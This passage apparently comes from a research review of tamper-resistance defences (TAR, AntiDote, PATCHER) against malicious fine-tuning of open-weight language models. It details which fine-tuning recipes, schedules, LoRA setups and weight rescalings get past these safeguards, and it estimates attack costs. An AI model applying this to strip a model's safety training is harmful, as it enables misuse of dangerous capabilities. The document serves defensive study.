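Their main result is that the amount of information left in a model can't provide such a certificate. They measure it as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. For filtering, they measure it between the released weights and the harmful data the developer left out, and for unlearning, between the model's internal representations and the right answers. In both cases, an attack can succeed in one step even when the mutual information is zero.

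The proof uses a model with one weight. Its input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always equal to the input, and the model's output is $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. For squared error, the attacker's loss is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - 1)^2 .$$

At $a = 0$ the gradient is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight to $a = 1$, where every answer is right. The model lacked the knowledge at $a = 0$ but learned it in one step, and the same would happen if the developer had kept all harmful data out of training.

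A model with two weights and output $abx$ shows the opposite problem. It also recovers in one step if released with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, but if both weights are zero, it never recovers under gradient descent because both gradients are exactly zero. The two versions have identical outputs, and neither contains any information. The second version's resistance is purely gradient obfuscation, since a small random change to the weights would let training proceed.

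Rosati and colleagues stress that this limits what can be guaranteed, and that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attacker. A guarantee would also need to limit how much progress an attacker can make at each point along every permitted attack. TAR's training objective is closer to this because it measures how harmful the model is during an attack, but only for the attackers it simulates.

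They also repeated part of the Deep Ignorance comparison. They rescaled some of the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, using the same general principle that SpecDef uses to make training harder. The table shows accuracy after 293 steps of fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the attack's training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% |
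| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once the scale of the weights is taken into account, but their results don't fully support this. The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on questions it had trained on, which it could partly memorise, but was still six points behind on new ones. With only three runs and standard deviations of up to five points, that gap could be real or noise. They also compare a filtered model at a favourable scale with an unfiltered one at its original scale, and their attacks were far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. The experiment does show that the scale of the weights accounts for some of the difference that O'Brien and colleagues attributed to missing knowledge.

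A smaller experiment separates knowledge from resistance more clearly. Rosati and colleagues taught a small text model, BERT-Tiny, a classification task and then removed the ability, leaving its accuracy close to chance. The model took an average of 252 steps to relearn the task, while a version that had never learned it took only 75. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two versions differed in other ways, including how well they did on the task they were meant to keep. In one further run, rescaling the first model's weights left its outputs unchanged but cut its relearning time from 280 steps to 25. Most of its resistance had come from the scale of its weights, which an attacker could easily change.

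## Whether simulating more attackers closes the gap

The best evidence that simulating more attackers helps comes from TAR's own development. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity safeguard with and without its two mixed attackers, which start on retain-set text and then switch to forget-set text. The table gives each version's average accuracy on the biosecurity questions after attack. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

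| Test attackers | Without the mixed training attackers | With them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed attackers | 58.7% | 29.7% | −29.0 |
| The other 24 | 43.8% | 35.7% | −8.1 |
| All 26 | 44.9% | 35.2% | −9.7 |

The safeguard's resistance generalised from the simulated sequence to other attackers in the same family. The mixed test attackers reverse the order, spending 200 steps on forget-set text and then 300 on retain-set text, and they run for nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. Resistance also seems to have generalised beyond that family. It improved less against each of the other 24 attackers, but together they account for about three quarters of the overall improvement.

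This is still a favourable test. The developers chose the new attackers because that family had broken earlier models, so the family was not really held out. They report only averages, so the 8 points could be a small gain against every attacker or a large gain against a few, such as the two that use only retain-set text. They also give no retain accuracy for the version without the addition, so some of the extra resistance could come from general damage to the model. The finished model's safeguards, trained against the mixed attackers, still failed when Qi and colleagues trained the model on retain-set text alone, for longer and with a different schedule.

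Tamirisa and colleagues nonetheless expect that future work "could easily address" TAR's weakness to LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates in the same way. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how many attackers a developer can practically simulate.

### What a wide range of attackers would cost

TAR's 750 rounds give each of its six biosecurity attackers about 125 simulated attacks. A broader set might combine four optimisers, three schedules, two choices of which weights to train, three datasets and four learning rates:

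$$4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 288, \qquad \frac{750}{288} \approx 2.6 .$$

Each of the 288 attackers would be simulated fewer than three times on average. If the program drew attackers at random, it would miss about 21 of them.

| Training attackers | Steps per attack | Attacks per attacker | Total simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 125 | 48,000 |
| 288 | 64 | 2.6 | 48,000 |
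| 288 | 64 | 125 | 2.3 million |
| 288 | 500 | 125 | 18 million |

The last row matches the length of TAR's test attacks and needs 375 times as many simulated steps as TAR used.

Adding attackers mainly lengthens training, because the program holds only one simulated attack in memory at a time, but memory is already tight. For an eight-billion-parameter model, AdamW's running averages add 16 billion numbers, and TAR must recreate them for every simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a newer defence called PATCHER, describes repeated memory failures when its developers tried to train TAR on a Llama model of this size, so they used the released TAR model instead.

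The loss of general ability may limit how many attackers a developer can simulate. Training against six attackers, together with Random Mapping, lowered the biosecurity model's retain accuracy by 12.6 points. Each new attacker adds another objective that the same weights must meet, and a developer who has to weaken the tamper-resistance loss to keep the model useful could lose the protection gained by adding attackers.

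### When a sparse sample is enough

A defender doesn't necessarily need to simulate every combination many times. If each choice made an attack stronger or weaker by a fixed amount, whatever the other choices were, then 12 numbers (a baseline and 11 differences from it) would describe the strength of all 288 attackers. In 750 random draws, each optimiser would appear about 188 times and LoRA about 375 times, so the defender would see every option often even though most combinations were rare.

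If pairs of choices also mattered, the description would need 59 numbers, which is still manageable because even the rarest pair would appear about 47 times. Sparse sampling fails when an attack works only through a particular combination of three or more choices. These counts are only a rough guide, because the outer loop adjusts weights and does not estimate effects. But training against some attackers still protects against others to the extent that they exploit the same weakness.

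Sampling more attackers could fix some of TAR's known failures but might not fix others. LoRA is a single option that the training attackers lacked, so random sampling could fill that gap. The learning-rate schedule is harder to cover because the version that worked reliably combined a long warm-up with a falling rate. If the defender's grid listed warm-up and falling rates as separate schedules, no number of draws would produce that combination.

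### Training against the worst attacker

Even with more sampled attackers, the defender still minimises an average over them. Suppose one attacker out of 288 restores biosecurity accuracy to 70.5% and the other 287 leave it at 28%. The one success raises the average by only 0.15 points, so preventing it would barely improve the outer loop's objective.

The obvious alternative is to find the strongest attacker in each round and train against that one:

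$$\min_\theta \Big[\max_{a \in A_{\text{train}}} H(a(\theta)) + \lambda R(\theta)\Big].$$

This objective is closer to the real threat, but the search takes a lot of compute. Trying ten attackers before each update would raise TAR's simulated steps from 48,000 to 480,000, and trying 40, as TamperBench's search does for each attack, would raise them to 1.9 million. A version that needs less compute could keep a running score for every attacker and sample the successful ones more often.

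If a defender trains only against the current worst attacker, the model may lose resistance to an earlier one, which then becomes the worst again, so training can cycle. Mixing in attackers that the model already resists would reduce this risk but require more simulated attacks. The worst attacker is also only the worst among those on the defender's list.

### Learning the attacker

A defender can train a model to produce attacks instead of listing them. MLAC did this in a small way by learning its attacker's prediction head and learning rate. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) goes much further by training a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network.

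The hypernetwork reads the language model's internal activations while the model processes a harmful request. For a chosen layer with weight matrix $W$, it then produces two small matrices $U$ and $V$, and the program replaces $W$ with $W + VU$. This is the same kind of change that LoRA makes, but it comes from a single calculation instead of a training run. Writing $\ell(y)$ for the log-probability that the altered model gives to a response, $y^{+}$ for a refusal and $y^{-}$ for a harmful answer, the two sides minimise

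$$L_{\text{attacker}} = -\log\sigma\big(\ell(y^{-}) - \ell(y^{+})\big), \qquad L_{\text{defender}} = -\log\sigma\big(\ell(y^{+}) - \ell(y^{-})\big).$$

The hypernetwork trains against the current defender, then the defender trains against the current hypernetwork, and the cycle repeats. The defender also has a second loss, which measures the model's general ability without the attacker's change.

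The hypernetwork produces harmful weight changes directly, so the defender does not have to simulate many of the combinations of optimiser, schedule and learning rate that an attacker could use to reach them. It also takes little compute, and the defender can avoid the first-order approximation because every calculation is differentiable.

However, the simulated attacks differ from real fine-tuning. The hypernetwork has an advantage over a real attacker because it can make a different change for every request, while a real attacker needs one set of weights that works for many. But it can make only low-rank changes, in one step, and a real attacker can train all the weights for thousands of steps. The defender might also learn to make its activations uninformative to the hypernetwork, which would weaken the simulated attack without removing the vulnerability. Retraining the hypernetwork as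 the defender changes should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on data in which one example in five was harmful. The table shows their results averaged over all ten.

| Defence | Harmful responses after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% |
| TAR | 29.0% |
| Booster | 9.6% |
| AntiDote | 7.4% |

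AntiDote also had a reported loss of less than 0.5% in general ability. But training against a learned attacker gave it only about a two-point advantage over Booster, a defence that simulates a single step of harmful training, and Booster did slightly better on one of the ten models.

Booster's good result suggests that this test was fairly easy. PATCHER's developers used the same proportion of harmful examples when they trained every weight of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps. With Booster, the model then gave harmful answers to 54.9% of requests on average, compared with 51.1% for ordinary safety training. Their model and scoring method were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Booster went from nearly the best defence to no better than ordinary safety training. They did not test AntiDote, and AntiDote's conference paper doesn't specify how long its fine-tuning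 attacks were or whether they changed all the weights.

Sanyal and colleagues also ran 52 further attacks, including prompts designed to defeat safeguards, manipulation of internal activations and changes to the weights. AntiDote scored low on harmfulness against most of them. But the four they discuss individually all work through the prompt, so 52 overstates how widely they tested resistance to fine-tuning.

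Against two of those four, Booster and TAR did slightly better than AntiDote. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that prompts full of harmless material "fooled" the hypernetwork, because the model's activations looked normal. This can't be the whole explanation, since the hypernetwork is used only during training.

### Longer attacks from a single recipe

PATCHER spends its computing budget on length instead of variety. It runs a 300-step attack, records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, and adds this same change to the model throughout the next 1,000 defensive steps. Each of those steps lowers

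$$\alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe responses to harmful requests and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The cycle repeats 15 times, for only 4,500 simulated attack steps in all. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model this took about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

Lengthening the simulated attacks from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved resistance, but further lengthening helped less. The developers suggest that the real attack uses different data and therefore follows a different path, which a longer simulation of the wrong path cannot correct. Their theory has the same limit. For an attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps at a small learning rate $\eta$, they bound the relative error in the defender's gradient by approximately

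$$\eta\big[M_{-}T_{\text{test}} + M_{+}G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big],$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the simulated horizon, $M_{-}$ and $M_{+}$ limit the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and $G$ limits how large the attacker's gradient is relative to the defender's. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. But the proof assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one, so it gives no guarantee against unfamiliar attackers.

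The tests of PATCHER measure overfitting unusually clearly because they include a control model with no simulated attackers. All the attacks in the table differed only in the source of their harmful examples. The figures are success rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, the training attacker's source | 51.1% | 20.9% |
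| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Toxic-DPO | 57.5% | 48.1% |

Switching from familiar to unfamiliar data strengthened the attack on the control by at most 6 points. It strengthened the attack on PATCHER by 14 points with PKU-SafeRLHF and 27 points with Toxic-DPO, so only a small part of the difference can be explained by the unfamiliar data making attacks stronger in general. PATCHER's advantage over the control shrank from 30 points on familiar data to 21 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 9 with Toxic-DPO, so some of its protection seems to depend on the attacker using data like the defender's.

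The contrast depends heavily on which language model judged the answers. When the developers regraded the attacks on familiar data with four other judges, PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training fell from about 30 points to between 3 and 6. They did not regrade the attacks on unfamiliar data. If PATCHER's real advantage on familiar data was small, there was less room for it to shrink on unfamiliar data.

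Average attack success also varied with the optimiser, from 4.0% with one unfamiliar optimiser to 44.9% with another, although the learning rate may have been a poor fit for the first. Changing the training loss raised success above 40%. With LoRA at the usual learning rate, PATCHER was about as vulnerable as ordinary safety training. The PATCHER paper proposes training against attackers with more varied optimisers, learning rates and losses.

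Simulating more attackers would strain the design, because a defender with a fixed budget has to choose between long attacks and many different ones. Fifteen simulated attacks could include only 5% of the 288 combinations above. Replacing the recorded change every 500 defensive steps instead of every 1,000 cut attack success on one set of requests from 18.2% to 11.0%, but the new attacks still used the same recipe.

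### Adding a different kind of attack

Training against weight changes sometimes helps against attacks that don't change the weights. PATCHER reduced the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 53.5% to 15.0% without simulating any prompt attacks. The benefit can also carry over between other kinds of attack. Kuo and colleagues changed the objective of existing safeguards to include an attack that needs no gradient-based training. This reduced the success of that attack, a second attack and the two combined by 10% to 20%. Some of these attacks had succeeded up to 96% of the time, so they would still often work even after a 20% reduction.

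Similar work on image classifiers began earlier. In 2017, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images made with several other, fixed classifiers. This variety made the classifier more resistant to attacks made with unfamiliar classifiers, but multi-step attacks that used its own gradients still worked. Those attacks are more like fine-tuning a published model.

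Later work combined different types of alteration, such as small changes to every pixel and larger changes to a few. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that training against one type could make a classifier more vulnerable to another. They then trained classifiers against several types, either by averaging over the types or by using the worst one for each picture. These classifiers resisted each type less well than classifiers trained against that type alone. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model.

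Better training methods recovered part of the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) combined three types of perturbation in each step of the simulated attack. Their classifier was 47.0% accurate on a standard set of small photographs when attackers could use any of the three, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

Broad training could be either easier or harder against fine-tuning attacks than against altered images. The proven trade-off concerns alterations that push a classifier's decisions in conflicting ways, whereas fine-tuning attackers largely want the same thing. Their methods also overlap, since full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can, so resistance might transfer better between them. But a fine-tuning attack has no natural maximum size, as an image alteration does, and simulating one takes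 the defender many training steps on a large model rather than the few dozen at most needed to find an image alteration.

### The attacker moves last

The developer has to choose the training attackers before release, however broad the set. A real attacker can then study the weights, see which methods fail and design a new one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this argument about prompt-based attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) cites that paper when discussing why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training. The attacker may also have optimisers and software that did not exist when the developer built the safeguard.

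While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues could add successful attacks to the simulation, but they can't do this for a model that is already public. They accept that attackers can eventually get round a tamper-resistant safeguard.

They reply that a safeguard can still increase the initial effort an attack takes, as one protection among several. Training doesn't have to cover every attack to do this. An attacker who picks recipes at random needs five attempts on average if one recipe in five works, and 50 if broader training reduces that to one in 50.

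The extra attempts may cost little. Qi and colleagues estimated that one of their 1,000-step attacks on TAR took about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. That is about 2.4 hours on hardware that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second, or five dollars at an illustrative price of two dollars an hour. Fifty attempts would cost about 250 dollars. That expense and the work of judging which attempts succeeded might discourage a casual user, but they would not stop an organised group. Once a working recipe is published, other attackers need only one attempt.

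Because attackers move last, training against a broader range of attacks can't guarantee resistance, but it can still be useful. A safeguard that fails against one recipe in 50 is better than one that fails against one in five, if it reduces general ability no more. It would be much better if the remaining successful attacks also required substantial resources, but attackers can provably reverse some methods of slowing training, which is a reason to be cautious about expecting this.

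### An experiment with held-out families

None of these studies changed only the diversity of the training attackers, as a direct test would. Tamirisa and colleagues added a family of attacks that they already knew to be dangerous, AntiDote replaced the whole simulation, and PATCHER changed both the length of the attack and the loss.

One group of models would train against six similar attackers, as TAR does, and another against a wide selection from the grid. Both would use the same initial safeguard, losses, horizon and total computation, so the second group would train against each attacker less often. The researcher would adjust the weight of the tamper-resistance loss until both groups had equal retain accuracy, because otherwise the more damaged model might appear more resistant.

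The test attackers should come from whole families that neither group encountered in training. Holding out one learning rate is too easy a test if training includes the rates on either side of it. Five suitable families would be LoRA, retain-only training, schedules that combine a warm-up with a falling rate, a group of related optimisers, and forget-set text from a new source. The researcher would train a separate broad model for each family, leaving that family out of training.

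Each test would include, say, ten versions of the attack with five data orders each, and the result would be the highest post-attack accuracy among attacked models that kept their general ability. Every model must get the same number of attempts, because the maximum tends to rise with more attempts. A model with ordinary unlearning would be the control for attack strength.

If narrow sampling is the main problem, the broad models should do clearly better against attack families they have never seen. If they improve only against the families they trained on, developers can patch individual weaknesses but should expect new ones. If they do no better even against the families they trained on, at the same computation and retain accuracy, the six-attacker design was not the main limit, and the next step would be to try a larger budget or a different kind of defence.

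The experiment is large but feasible. Three training runs per design would produce three narrow models and 15 broad ones, which takes 864,000 simulated steps at TAR's usual length. Testing them and one control takes 1,750 attacks of 500 steps each, or 875,000 steps. The total is about 36 times the number of simulated steps used to train one TAR safeguard. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters instead of eight billion, the experiment would take roughly seven times the computation of that safeguard, not counting tuning and scoring.
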